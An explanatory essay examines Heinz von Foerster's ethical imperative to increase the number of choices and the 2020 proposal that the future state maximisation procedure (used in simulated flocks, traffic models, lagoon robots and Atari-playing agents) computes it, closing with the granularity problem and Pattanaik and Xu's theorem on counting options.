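# Acting to increase future options: von Foerster's ethical imperative and future state maximisation

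## Von Foerster's imperative and the proposal to compute it

In 1973 the physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) proposed an ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Designers and family therapists have often quoted it, mostly as a maxim. In 2020 Hannes Hornischer, Simon Plakolb, Georg Jäger and Manfred Füllsack argued that a known computational procedure, future state maximisation (FSX), comes very close to carrying it out. In FSX, an agent picks the action that leaves it the most reachable future states. Whether FSX matches the imperative depends partly on what von Foerster meant, which takes some work to establish, and partly on what one has to add to his sentence before a machine can follow it.

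### Von Foerster and second-order cybernetics

Von Foerster came from Vienna. In his first book, published in 1948, he tried to explain forgetting by changes in large molecules. He recalls in *Understanding Understanding* (2003) that the publisher sent the manuscript to Erwin Schrödinger, who did not believe a word of it but could find no error in the mathematics. The book got him into a series of meetings in New York on "circular causal and feedback mechanisms", whose regulars included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The group made him editor of its proceedings so that he would learn English quickly. He proposed naming the meetings after Wiener's new book, *Cybernetics*. From 1958 until the mid-1970s he ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois.

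Cybernetics studies systems whose actions come back to them as signals. A girl reaching for a light switch, for example, watches her hand and corrects its movement until it arrives. An observer can predict that she will reach the switch but not the path her hand will take. The example comes from an interview appended to von Foerster's *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), where he also defines first-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observing systems. Second-order cybernetics treats the scientist as part of the system being studied. He argued that because it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, a complete theory would have to account for its own writing.

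That focus on the observer contributed to radical constructivism. In *Act always so as to increase the number of scientific perspectives*, Riegler (2005) describes it as the view that our cognitive apparatus brings forth the world out of experiences. Poerksen (2004) writes in *The Certainty of Uncertainty* that the founding constructivists accept that an external world exists and deny only that anyone can know it independently of the knower.

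### The lecture of 1973

The imperative first appears on the last page of von Foerster's *On Constructing a Reality* (1973), a lecture given at a conference on environmental design research in Blacksburg, Virginia. That lecture grew out of another from the same year, *Computing a Reality*, whose audience helped shape the argument.

Nearly all of the Blacksburg lecture is about perception. Von Foerster argues that "the environment as we perceive it is our invention" and supports this with a series of demonstrations. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, yet nobody sees a hole there. When experimenters played the single word "cogitate" on a loop to about 200 people, the listeners began to hear other words, 758 in all, including "cut the steak" and "marmalade". Von Foerster says that nerve cells register how much stimulation they receive but not what kind of thing caused it, so the brain must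 compute colours and sounds. By computing, he means any operation, numerical or not, that transforms or rearranges things or symbols. His use of the word therefore lends no particular support to a numerical version of his ethics.

Von Foerster moves to ethics in less than a page. He argues that the nervous system organises itself to compute a stable reality and regulates its own regulation. This is autonomy, and whoever alone decides how to act is responsible for the act. He then asks whether, if I invent my environment, I am the only real thing in it. He imagines a gentleman in a bowler hat who believes that he alone is real. The gentleman's imaginary world contains figures much like himself, each of whom could make the same claim, and the claims cannot all be true. Von Foerster appeals to a "principle of relativity", which rules out a hypothesis that holds for each of two parties separately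 but not for both together. He adds that nobody can prove this principle and that he is free to adopt or reject it. If he adopts it, the centre of the world is neither himself nor the other person but the relation between them, which he expresses as "Reality = Community".

Von Foerster then asks what the consequences are for ethics and aesthetics, and answers in just two lines. One is the ethical imperative, and the other is the aesthetical imperative, "If you desire to see, learn how to act."

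Von Foerster gave no derivation of his imperative. A plausible one would be that if other people are as autonomous as I am, and autonomy consists in deciding how to act, then taking them seriously means leaving them things to decide. But the rule as he printed it does not mention other people.

### Deciding undecidable questions

Von Foerster added to the argument seventeen years later, on 4 October 1990 (the date given in Pangaro's *Invitation to Recursioning*), when he opened a congress of family therapists in Paris with the address "Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics". Its central distinction is between decidable and undecidable questions.

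Von Foerster's example of a decidable question is whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. It takes under two seconds to answer, and would take no longer if the number had seven million digits, since only the last digit matters. Decidable questions can also be very hard. He considers Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, worth pursuing because it belongs to a framework of logical relations in which one can get from any point to any other. On this view, the answer is already fixed, even if no one has found it.

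This overstates what mathematics can do, and von Foerster more or less concedes the point right afterwards by bringing in Kurt Gödel. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had built a system meant to be free of undecidable statements, but Gödel proved in 1931 that systems of this kind contain some. Von Foerster then leaves formal logic, saying that one does not need giants to find undecidable questions, because they are all around.

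His example is how the universe came into being. "Nobody was there to watch it", and people have given very different answers: a single act of creation some thousands of years ago, a universe without beginning or end, a Big Bang. Taken at face value, the example is weak, because it suggests that an undecidable question is one for which evidence is missing, and better telescopes might supply that evidence. Two interviewers, Albert Müller and Karl Müller, put roughly that objection to him. His reply, which Sweeting quotes in *Undeciding the Decidable*, compares astrophysics to chess. Once people agree to play the game called astrophysics, with its telescopes and its spectroscopy, the question of origins has an answer within the rules, but no rule had settled which game to play. Sweeting concludes that undecidability in this sense has nothing to do with a shortage of evidence. A question is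 decidable if the framework in which someone asks it provides a way to reach the answer, even if nobody has yet done so, and undecidable otherwise.

Von Foerster bases what he calls his metaphysical postulate on this distinction: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." He means this fairly literally. Someone who works out that 3,396,714 is even decides nothing, because the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer. When no framework compels an answer, the person who gives one is free, and therefore responsible for it. Much of the address is about how people avoid this responsibility. Hierarchies let everyone say "I was told to do X". Politicians announce that they have no choice. Scientists appeal to objectivity, which removes the observer, and the observer's responsibility, from the description. Behind all these he sees a prior undecidable question,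 whether I am apart from the universe, looking at it through a peephole, or a part of it, so that whenever I act I change both myself and the universe.

Von Foerster calls anyone who decides an undecidable question a metaphysician. He restates the imperative by imagining Metaphysics as a woman who asks her younger sister, Ethics, what advice to take back to metaphysicians. Ethics replies that they should "always try to act so as to increase the number of choices".

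The new setting changes the rule considerably. In 1973 it was an unexplained consequence of a theory of perception. In 1990 it was advice for situations in which nothing outside the person fixes the answer. It concerns what an answer leaves open afterwards and does not specify which answer to give. The new setting also creates a difficulty for anyone hoping to compute the rule, because a computation is a very clear example of a framework that fixes its answers in advance.

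### "Thou shalt" and "I shall"

In the Paris address, von Foerster draws a second distinction, between moral codes and ethics. He says moral codes originate with people who regard themselves as independent observers of the world and can therefore tell others "Thou shalt" or "Thou shalt not". Ethics originates with people who regard themselves as participants and can only tell themselves "I shall" or "I shall not". The original wording of his imperative takes the form of a moral code. He draws on a remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which he translates as "It is clear that ethics cannot be articulated", and says he tries to speak so that ethics is implicit in whatever he is talking about and never turns into moralising.

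"Act always so as to increase the number of choices" is a command to everyone, and von Foerster later reworded it to apply only to himself. He did not correct the old wording when Yveline Rey read it back to him in the interview after the address, but made up another imperative for therapists ("If you want to be yourself, change!"). A booklet of his maxims from a 1995 conference, *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc*, gives the familiar sentence in the copy now online and then, as the preferred form, "I always act so as to increase the number of choices." Another version, reproduced in *Happy 105th Birthday Heinz* (2016), softens this to "I always try to act". In *Understanding Systems*, his book of conversations with the journalist Bernhard Poerksen, he said that he had not chosen the original words very carefully and should have written,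 "Heinz, act always as to increase the number of choices". Dodig-Crnkovic quotes the remark in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* and takes it as a sign that, for von Foerster, ethics had to stay in the background.

The imperative's addressee changed from everyone to the people facing undecidable questions to von Foerster himself, but the aim in every version is to increase "the number of choices". That phrase is unclear in two ways. Pangaro, who knew von Foerster, reports that he disliked it when people substituted the word "options", because it suggested a heap of arbitrary variations rather than a thoughtful set of viable alternatives. Sweeting points out that "choices" can also mean either the things one chooses between or the acts of choosing. A formal treatment has to keep these apart, so it needs "option" to mean anything that could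 be chosen, good or bad, and "choice" to mean the act. If Pangaro's recollection is right, merely counting options in this sense may not capture what von Foerster had in mind.

### The proposal of 2020

Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack present FSX as a "computational interpretation" of the imperative in "Foresight Rather than Hindsight?", an article in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*. In their usage, FSX covers several methods that researchers had developed separately, including empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes. In all these methods, the agent receives no particular goal. It looks ahead to see how much each available action would leave open, and takes the one that leaves the most. They claim that von Foerster's rule corresponds almost literally to this procedure.

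Its authors disclaim any intention of entering a debate on ethics. They do not argue that an agent running FSX behaves well, or that people ought to imitate it. This makes the claim a good deal safer, but it does not put it out of reach of von Foerster's texts. To offer a computational *interpretation* of a rule is to say something about what the rule means, and then it matters that he meant viable alternatives, say, or that he ended up addressing the rule only to himself. (The four did know about the rewording and mention it in a footnote.)

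The journal printed the article with replies from other researchers, several of whom resisted this point. *Control and Behavior* accepts the similarity but prefers the term "computational overlap". *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* (2020), written from the perspective of empowerment research, criticises both the umbrella term and its link to the imperative. Nadin objects that every model is partial above a certain threshold of complexity. The four replied in *Authors' Response FSX Models and Their Building Blocks* (2020), revisiting their core terms and whether FSX and the imperative are compatible.

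### What it takes to formalise a rule

Formalising a rule of conduct means restating it so that the situation and the rule together determine an action, or a set of equally good actions, without further judgement from whoever applies it. "Move to the square with the highest number" is formal in this sense, whereas "be kind" still requires judgement.

The usual method starts with a list of states and a list of actions. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at the level of detail the model uses. A world model gives the state *f*(*s*, *a*) that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, or the probabilities of several following states if the outcome is uncertain. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers, and a state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it within the horizon. The method also needs a quantity to compute from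 all this and a rule for acting on that quantity.

A simple example with all of these parts is an agent in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The agent can step left, step right or stay put, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. The state is the number of the agent's square, the quantity is the number of reachable states, and the horizon is two steps. From square 1 the agent can reach squares 1, 2 and 3, so the count is three. The count is four from square 2 and five from square 3. If the agent starts on square 2 and its rule is to go where the count is highest, it steps right to square 3 and stays there.

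If the horizon is shortened to one step, the count is two from square 1 and three from both square 2 and square 3, so the agent on square 2 no longer has any reason to move. The advice changed only because the modeller chose a different horizon, and von Foerster's imperative does not specify which horizon is right.

The same goes for most of what the toy case takes for granted. Reading the imperative word by word, a formaliser has five things to supply:

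1. Options. "Choices" has to become a list of items. In the corridor they are squares, but they could as well have been single steps, or whole routes, and the list would come out different each time.

2. A measure. "Number" suggests plain counting, with every item worth one. Someone who shares von Foerster's distaste for arbitrary variations will want something else.

3. A world model and a horizon. "Act so as to" refers to consequences, and an agent can take account of consequences only as far as it can predict them, and only as far ahead as it looks.

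4. A decision rule. "Increase" asks for more than there was before, or perhaps more than there would otherwise have been. It does not obviously ask for the most possible, which is what FSX goes for. "Always" adds that the rule has no days off.

5. A beneficiary. No word in the sentence corresponds to this one. The corridor has a single occupant, so the question of whose options count never comes up there. Von Foerster arrived at his rule by way of a man in a bowler hat who had to admit that he was not alone.

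## The procedure of future state maximisation

FSX turns most of that list into arithmetic. The plainest version appears in Charlesworth and Turner's *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), a study of simulated flocks, though the routine will run on anything that has states, actions and a world model. At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It takes each available action *a* in turn and works out, with the world model, everything that could follow. After the first action come all the possible second actions, after each of those all the possible third actions, and so on up to the horizon. The result is a branching tree.
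2. It collects the states that occur anywhere in the branch beginning with *a* and strikes out the duplicates. What remains is a set, *S*(*a*).
3. It gives *a* a weight equal to the size of that set, |*S*(*a*)|.
4. It carries out the action with the largest weight, throws the tree away, and builds a new one from wherever it has ended up.

Because the agent removes duplicates, the weight measures the variety in a branch, not just its size. Charlesworth and Turner illustrate this with an agent that has four on-off sensors and two actions. One action leads to four sensor patterns, but two of them are repeats, so it scores 2. The other leads to four different patterns, so it scores 4 and the agent chooses it.

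The agent uses the tree only to rank its possible next moves. It has no plan to visit the states it counted, and it may never reach most of them.

### A board of 100 cells

The corridor's rules carry over to a board of ten by ten cells, on which the agent can also move up and down. With a horizon of two steps, an agent in the middle of the board can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, and eight more beyond those. In the middle of an edge the wall cuts the number to 9, and in a corner two walls cut it to 6. Around any one corner, the counts are:

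| | Against the side wall | One cell in from the side | Two or more cells in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the bottom wall | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| One cell up from the bottom | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Two or more cells up | 9 | 12 | 13 |

Suppose the agent scores each action by the count at the cell it leads to. Charlesworth and Turner include the first move in the horizon, so in their terms the horizon here is three. In the corner, staying put or bumping into either wall scores 6, while a step along either wall scores 8. From there a step inward scores 11, the next step 12 and the one after that 13. The agent has then moved four times from the corner and reached a cell with the highest possible count.

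After that, the agent's moves depend on how the programmer breaks ties, because all 36 cells that are at least two steps in from every wall score 13. The rule allows any action that keeps the agent within this block. If ties break at random, the agent wanders around the block indefinitely. If the program takes the first of the tied actions on its list and the list begins with "stay", the agent never moves again. If the list begins with "up, down", the agent moves to the top of the block and then alternates between stepping down and up.

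### Walkers

The computation needed to build the whole tree grows quickly with the horizon. With five actions available at each step, there are 625 possible sequences over four steps and nearly ten million over ten. Many FSX programs therefore sample the tree.

Plakolb (2020), who also co-wrote the 2020 article, describes the procedure in *Using the Future State Maximization paradigm*, a report on simulated traffic. When a car has to choose an action, the program creates "walkers", imaginary copies of the car. Each walker takes random actions until it reaches the horizon, and the program records the first one. If a walker leaves the road or hits another car, the program replaces it with a copy of a surviving walker, including that walker's recorded first action. At the end, the car takes the first action recorded for most of the walkers. If the actions form a continuous range, as steering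 angles do, it takes the average of the recorded first actions.

This takes less computation than a full count, but it measures something different. On the ten-by-ten board, where the walls are harmless, no walker dies. Each of the five actions then ends up with about a fifth of the walkers wherever the agent stands, so the method doesn't favour leaving a corner. If touching a wall is fatal, the agent does move inward. The method therefore estimates which first action gives random behaviour the best chance of surviving. That may be close enough to keeping one's options open on a road, where most bad futures are crashes, but not on a board without crashes.

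Sampling can also miss reachable states. Suppose only one of the 625 four-step sequences leads through a narrow gap to a particular state. With 300 random walkers, the program would find that state in less than 40% of runs. A full count would include it every time and give it the same weight as any other state.

### What the printed pseudocode computes

The 2020 article includes pseudocode for FSX, and that pseudocode does not compute |*S*(*a*)| either.

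One listing comes from *Fractal AI* (2018) by Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, who call it "just a simple starting point" for a longer algorithm. It sends out walkers at random, applies a reward function to each one's final state, and takes the first action of the walker with the highest reward. The variety of the states does not affect the decision. If there is a large reward in a corner of the ten-by-ten board, an agent within reach of it will walk into the corner and stay there, even though it can reach the fewest other cells from a corner.

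One could try to fix the listing by setting the reward to 1 in every live state and 0 in every dead one. All the surviving walkers would then tie for first place. If the program breaks ties at random, it picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the survivors, which is a noisier form of Plakolb's survival count.

Another listing in the article counts the states that each walker visits. A walker follows a single path, and a path of two moves touches at most three cells, whether it starts in the corner or in the middle of the board. This count therefore misses von Foerster's "number", although it sounds much closer to it. The difference between 6 and 13 reachable cells appears only when many paths are pooled. Adding up the walkers' totals would not help, because a cell crossed by ten walkers would be counted ten times. An easy fix is to group the walkers by their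 first action and count the distinct states that each group visited.

The longer algorithm in *Fractal AI* does take variety into account. After every move, the program compares each walker with another picked at random, measures the distance between their states, and multiplies that distance by the walker's own reward. Walkers with a low product tend to jump to the position of walkers with a higher one and take over their remembered first action, a step called cloning. The walkers therefore gather where rewards are high, but not all in one place. An exponent on the reward, alpha, sets how much reward counts relative to distance. The default, 1, gives them equal weight. At 0, only distance and survival count, a setting that Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester describe as "a goal-less intelligence" and compare to an autopilot that can keep a plane out of danger almost indefinitely.

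(The pseudocode for this algorithm contains a slip of its own. The test for cloning has its inequality the wrong way round, so that, taken literally, only a walker with a score of exactly zero would ever jump. The Atari experiments ran on separate Python code.)

An agent using Charlesworth and Turner's count therefore maximises only its options, and the same is more or less true of Fractal AI with alpha at 0. It is not true of the listing that picks the best-rewarded walker, or of Fractal AI at its default setting. Plakolb seems to have been well aware of this. In his traffic report, dated October 2020, he writes that Fractal AI "rather maximizes reward", and that no clear definition of an FSX algorithm exists. This is a serious problem for a proposal about what von Foerster's sentence means, because a reward function ranks outcomes in advance and the sentence contains no such ranking.

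### Flocks

Charlesworth and Turner's experiment has no reward function. The agents, usually 50 of them, are discs of radius 1 on an endless flat plane. At each time step an agent can hold its course at a speed of 8, 10 or 12, or turn 15 degrees left or right at a speed of 10. It sees through a ring of 40 sensors. Each sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field of view and 0 otherwise, and the 40 readings together are the agent's state. The horizon is four steps. To predict what it would see after each sequence of moves, an agent assumes that all the others will keep moving in a straight line.

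The agents fly in the same direction and stay together, although no rule in this set-up requires them to do either. Charlesworth and Turner measure alignment on a scale where 1 means that every agent is heading exactly the same way. Their flock scored about 0.98, within one per cent of a typical value for starlings. Like large starling flocks, it is neither transparent nor opaque (roughly as many sensors read 1 as read 0), and the distance over which its members' movements correlate grows with the size of the flock. Collisions were roughly 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control.

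A rule for maximising variety produces an orderly flock, which seems odd. Charlesworth and Turner attribute this to the agents counting only future variety. From a tight, aligned formation, an agent can reach many different views of its neighbours through small changes of speed and direction. If the agents all flew off in different directions, each would soon have little to look at.

That explanation also shows how much the result depends on treating views as states. An agent alone on the plane would see 40 zeros wherever it went, and all five actions would score 1. Only neighbours can vary an agent's view, so it is less surprising that agents stay near them. If the states were positions on the plane, an agent could find as many alone as in company. The design also helps keep collisions rare. The discs can pass through each other without resistance, but the program ends any branch of the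 tree at a predicted collision and counts nothing beyond it. Charlesworth and Turner state this openly, but they also describe collision avoidance as emerging without being encoded, which is true only if the pruning doesn't count as encoding.

The flock forms over a broad range of settings, but not all. As the horizon drops below four steps, a flock of 50 becomes less stable and agents break away more often. If the agents start out widely scattered or facing in many directions, they cannot see the orderly state from where they are, and the flock splits into smaller groups. The number of sensors also matters, because an agent with too few cannot tell one view from another, and with too many every view is unique, so counting distinct views no longer helps it choose between branches. At a horizon of four, each of the five branches contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 points, so every branch without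 a collision would score 156.

Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network on ten million of their agents' decisions. The network receives the current view, the previous view and the speed, and outputs one of the five moves. It does not build a tree or count futures, but the flocks it steers look much like the originals. Charlesworth and Turner take this as a sign that an animal brain could do something similar. An observer who sees such a flock therefore cannot conclude that its members are counting futures.

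Turner's group has continued to work on this model. In a conference paper, Devereux and Turner score actions by entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent's possible views are spread. They report that flocks stay together when agents look about five or more steps ahead and fragment at shorter horizons. Whether agents could see through one another made no qualitative difference. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), they acknowledge that the agents' picture of the world is not quite consistent, since each agent seeks variety but assumes that all the others fly straight. Charlesworth and Turner had tried other assumptions in the earlier study and found some under which the predicted degree of alignment matches the actual one.

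The 2020 article treats empowerment as a form of FSX, but work from outside the group suggests that flocking depends on the details of the procedure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) reports that agents that each maximise their own empowerment sort themselves into bands travelling in opposite directions, whereas FSX agents align and stay together. The empowerment agents also differ in other ways, such as moving continuously instead of picking from a short list of moves, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to the measure.

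### Leaders

The 2020 article also draws on research into leadership in human groups. In *Leadership in Moving Human Groups*, Boos, Pritz and colleagues (2014) had people play a computer game called HoneyComb, in which they moved around a virtual field and earned money for reaching goals. The players could see only the movements of those near them. A minority who knew of a particular goal could still lead an uninformed majority to it by movement alone.

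The experiment shows that people can coordinate with very little information. It does not directly support FSX, because the players were paid for reaching a goal, but researchers might try to reproduce their pattern of behaviour with an FSX model.

Turley and Turner (2026) have since simulated a similar situation in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*. They used 50 flocking agents, again with five moves, 40 sensors and a horizon of four. Two groups, of one, three or five agents each, had preferred directions on opposite sides. A biased agent scores each action by how well it fits the preferred direction, multiplied by the strength of the preference, plus the variety of future views the action leaves open. The other agents consider only variety, and no agent can tell which of the others are biased.

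Turley and Turner varied the strength and the angle of the preference, ran each simulation for up to 500 steps and averaged over 50 runs. If the preference was weak or the angle small, the flock stayed together. At intermediate values, the biased agents left and took some of the others with them. If the preference was strong and the angle large, they left without the others. A strong preference for a small change of course disrupted the flock about as much as a weak preference for a large one. In a further test, all agents also aligned themselves with their four nearest neighbours. This held the flock together better, unless the alignment term was so strong that it outweighed the variety term. The flock then broke into several groups whose members were aligned with each other.

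Maximising the variety of future states keeps a flock together but gives it no destination, so Turley and Turner had to add a term for where to go to get any member to lead. People who try to live by von Foerster's rule will probably also need other reasons for choosing one direction over another.

### Robots under the lagoon

The 2020 article's example of a robot swarm comes from earlier work by its first author. *CIMAX* (Hornischer, Varughese and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for robots that monitor the lagoon of Venice, where the oxygen sometimes drops so low in places that animals die. A swarm entirely inside or entirely outside a low-oxygen area collects little information about it, so the algorithm steers the swarm towards the boundary.

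Each robot takes a reading and sends it by flashes of light to its neighbours, which add their own readings and pass the message on. Each robot prefers the direction from which the readings with the largest variance came. The robots then adjust their preferences slightly towards those they receive from one another until they all agree.

In simulations with 61 robots and a sharp boundary, the swarm always found the boundary if it started within two and a half times a robot's perception range. From further away, it wandered at random and sometimes reached the boundary by chance. For the physical test, the team lined up four robots in a laboratory, out of the water, and used two projectors to light parts of the floor. They tested six patterns of light five times each, and the robots chose the right direction in all 30 trials. The robots also succeeded in five more trials in which the light changed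 halfway through. They signalled their chosen direction with coloured lamps instead of moving, because this model can only rise and sink.

This is clever engineering, but it is FSX only in a very loose sense. The robots compare readings they have already taken, without a world model or a tree of futures. They also favour high variance, which is different from a large number of distinct states. Four readings of 0, 0, 5 and 5 have a variance of 6.25 and contain two distinct values, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1.25 and contain four. The robots therefore prefer the first set, although an agent that counted distinct states would prefer the second.

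### Atari games

*Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (Hernandez Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis, 2018) reports results for the Fractal AI algorithm on 55 Atari games. The algorithm outscored an average human with two hours of practice in 51 games and the best earlier program in 49. In 25 games, it either beat the human record or "solved" the game, meaning that it reached the highest score the software allows or could keep playing indefinitely. It also needed far less computation than a standard planning method. On Beam Rider, it simulated 946 moves per decision, compared with three million for the standard method, and scored about 40 times as many points.

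Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues present the algorithm as maximising an agent's future freedom of action, but the game score enters it directly as the reward in each walker's product, so the walkers gather where points are available. A programmer also sets a flag that marks some states as dead. They selected the settings for each game, such as the horizon and the number of walkers, "by experimentation and intuition".

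The study has no control runs of the same games with the score term switched off, so it cannot show how much of the skill comes from keeping future options open and how much from pursuing points. That comparison would be easy to make and would settle the question.

The walkers also had a great advantage over most of their competitors because they explored copies of the game itself, which gave them a perfect world model. Programs that learn to play from experience have no such model. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester acknowledge this in *Fractal AI*, calling the comparison with learning programs "apples-to-bananas". The tests in that document covered 50 games and used two versions of the algorithm. One decides move by move. The other searches only for a high score, growing a single tree from the start of the game until some path reaches a target score and then playing back the best path.

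Another experiment in *Fractal AI* makes the role of the reward especially clear. A simulated rocket has to catch falling rocks with a hook on a rubber band and drop them in a marked zone. With 300 walkers and a horizon of two seconds, it caught and delivered several rocks in a row. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester wrote a reward that rises as the hook gets nearer to its target and jumps to 100 when it arrives, and multiplied it by the rocket's health. Without that reward, the rocket might well have flown safely for hours, but nothing would have steered it towards the rocks.

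### Competence and ethics

The flocks are the best evidence that keeping futures open can by itself produce competent behaviour, because the agents are given no score or destination. With only this one rule, they avoid collisions, stay together and recover from small disturbances. It is much less certain whether animals follow such a rule. Charlesworth and Turner suggest that it would help them survive, since an animal with many ways of moving relative to its neighbours can more easily dodge a predator. They compare this with chess, where a losing player feels the options running out. But their model has no predators and its agents neither die nor breed, so the survival advantage remains a conjecture.

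The experiments show very little about ethics. The researchers measured alignment, collisions, game scores and agreement on a direction, but not whether an agent's actions left others with more or fewer reachable states. Each agent in Charlesworth and Turner's main experiment treats its neighbours as discs that move in straight lines and make patterns on its sensors. It would calculate the same weights if they were inanimate objects on the same course, though the flock may look considerate. Von Foerster's gentleman in the bowler hat, who believed that he alone was real, could therefore follow this procedure and keep his belief.

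Plakolb noticed that all the FSX models published by 2020 had produced cooperation. For his purposes this was a defect, because real drivers often make things worse for everyone and a realistic traffic model has to allow for that. He therefore simulated FSX cars on a stretch of road, in some cases with an obstacle blocking a lane, to find out whether cooperation could also break down. Plakolb and Strelkovskii (2023), in *Applicability of the Future State Maximization Paradigm to Agent-Based Modeling*, continued this work as a case study of "socially sub-optimal" behaviour, using FSX to simulate how people actually behave, including when they drive badly.

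A test more relevant to von Foerster's rule would let an agent increase its own future options by reducing another agent's, for instance by blocking the only doorway between two rooms. Researchers would then count the states each agent could reach.

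## What counts as one option

A modeller has to decide when two states are different before counting the states that an agent can reach. Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. Action A takes it to a paint shop, where it can be painted any of three shades of grey before going on to either of two places. Action B takes it to a crossroads, from which it can go to any of four places without changing shade. If the model records both place and shade, A leads to six states and B to four, so an FSX agent takes A. If it records only place, A leads to two states and B still leads to four, so the agent takes B.

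The robot, the paint and the roads are the same in both cases, and both descriptions are correct. The models differ only in granularity, meaning how finely they distinguish one state from another.

The level of detail in a description can change which of two systems has more options, so a finer description is not necessarily better just because it leaves less out. Consider a trolley on a straight rail 100 metres long and a robot on wheels in a room of five metres by five. On a grid with one-metre cells, the trolley has 100 possible positions and the robot has 25. If the modeller shrinks the cells to ten centimetres for both, the trolley has 1,000 positions and the robot has 2,500, which reverses the ranking. At 25 centimetres they tie, with 400 each. Without a grid, both have infinitely many positions, so plain counting cannot rank them.

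A proportion also depends on how actions are divided into options. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed measuring freedom by listing actions and dividing the number a person is free to do by the number on the list. Someone who is free to do one of two listed actions scores 1/2. If the permitted action is listed as three separate variants, the same person scores 3/4.

Some comparisons cannot be reversed by changing the granularity. If A leads to every state that B leads to, regrouping the states may produce a tie but cannot put B ahead. In the corridor of five squares, every square reachable from square 1 is also reachable from square 2, and every square reachable from square 2 is also reachable from square 3, so the advice to move towards the middle is fairly safe. Such cases are rare. On the ten-by-ten board, an agent in the corner can get two cells up the side wall in two steps, but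 an agent one cell along the bottom wall cannot. Neither set of reachable cells contains the other. If B leads to at least two states, and A does not lead to one of them, a modeller can put B ahead by merging all the states A leads to into one.

The economist Amartya Sen met a similar problem when comparing countries. He argues for describing people's options as things they are able to do or be, such as living long or getting about, because two people with identical bicycles do not have the same options if one of them cannot ride. This description can rank countries differently from income per head, which can stand for the range of goods people are able to buy. In 1984 income per head was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka.

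A modeller who leaves out shade has therefore already taken a view about what matters. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, makes a general claim of this kind about humans and other animals. Psychologists and philosophers usually look for an agent's values in the rewards it attaches to outcomes or in the worth it expects from actions. Aronowitz argues that this is incomplete, because value can also lie in how the agent divides up the space of possible states. If so, an FSX agent without a reward function can still have values, and it has them from whoever wrote its list of states. (In the simulated flocks, that was partly a matter of how many sensors each agent had.)

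### The theorem of Pattanaik and Xu

Suppose the list of options is settled. The economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), worked out what follows from some modest assumptions about ranking sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. Write *A* ≽ *B* for "set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*", *A* ≻ *B* for "more" and *A* ~ *B* for "equally much". They assume three axioms:

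1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {*x*} ~ {*y*} for any options *x* and *y*. A person with one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} whenever *x* and *y* are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if *x* belongs to neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their order unchanged.

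If the ranking is also transitive (*A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C* together give *A* ≽ *C*) and the sets are finite, the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one where *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many elements as *B*.

In the proof, we swap one member *a* of a set for an option *c* outside it. By the first axiom, {*a*} ~ {*c*}. We then add the other members of the set to both sides, one at a time. By independence, the two sides remain equal in freedom, so the swap makes no difference. A series of such swaps turns any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

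When two sets differ in size, the larger offers more freedom. If *g* is an option outside a set *F*, the second axiom gives {*f*, *g*} ≻ {*f*} for any member *f* of *F*. Adding the rest of *F* to both sides gives *F* ∪ {*g*} ≻ *F*, so adding an option always increases freedom. If *A* is larger than *B*, then *A* has a subset of the same size as *B* that offers equal freedom, and each further member of *A* adds more.

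Pattanaik and Xu call this result the "naive principle" of counting the available options, and they did not mean to recommend it. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they regarded it as a sort of impossibility theorem, since such a crude conclusion suggests that at least one of the axioms should be rejected. FSX in its simplest form ranks actions by this principle. Defending the count as a measure of freedom of choice therefore requires accepting all three axioms, and a critic who finds it too crude has to say which one to reject.

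The theorem does not determine how to count states in the paint shop, because counting them by place and shade satisfies all three axioms, and so does counting them by place alone. The axioms apply to a list of options that somebody has already drawn up, which leaves out any that nobody has yet conceived. The ranking also does not depend on why an option is missing. If someone cannot have a career in football, the count is the same whether they are physically unable to play or the state bars people of their race from playing.

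### A train and two cars

Pattanaik and Xu themselves gave the best-known counterexample. By the first axiom, {train} ~ {blue car}, since each set contains one means of transport. If a red car becomes available in both cases, independence gives {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}. But someone who can choose between a train and a car surely has more freedom than someone who can choose only the colour of the car.

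They concluded that independence is the axiom that fails. A red car adds much to a train but very little to a blue car, so adding it to both sets can change their order. One could instead keep all three axioms by listing the two cars as a single option, but this works only if colour matters to nobody. If colour matters slightly, any list must either ignore it or treat it as being as important as the difference between a car and a train. Van Hees proves more generally that the counting rule fits axioms that take account of similarity only if every option is equally different from every other.

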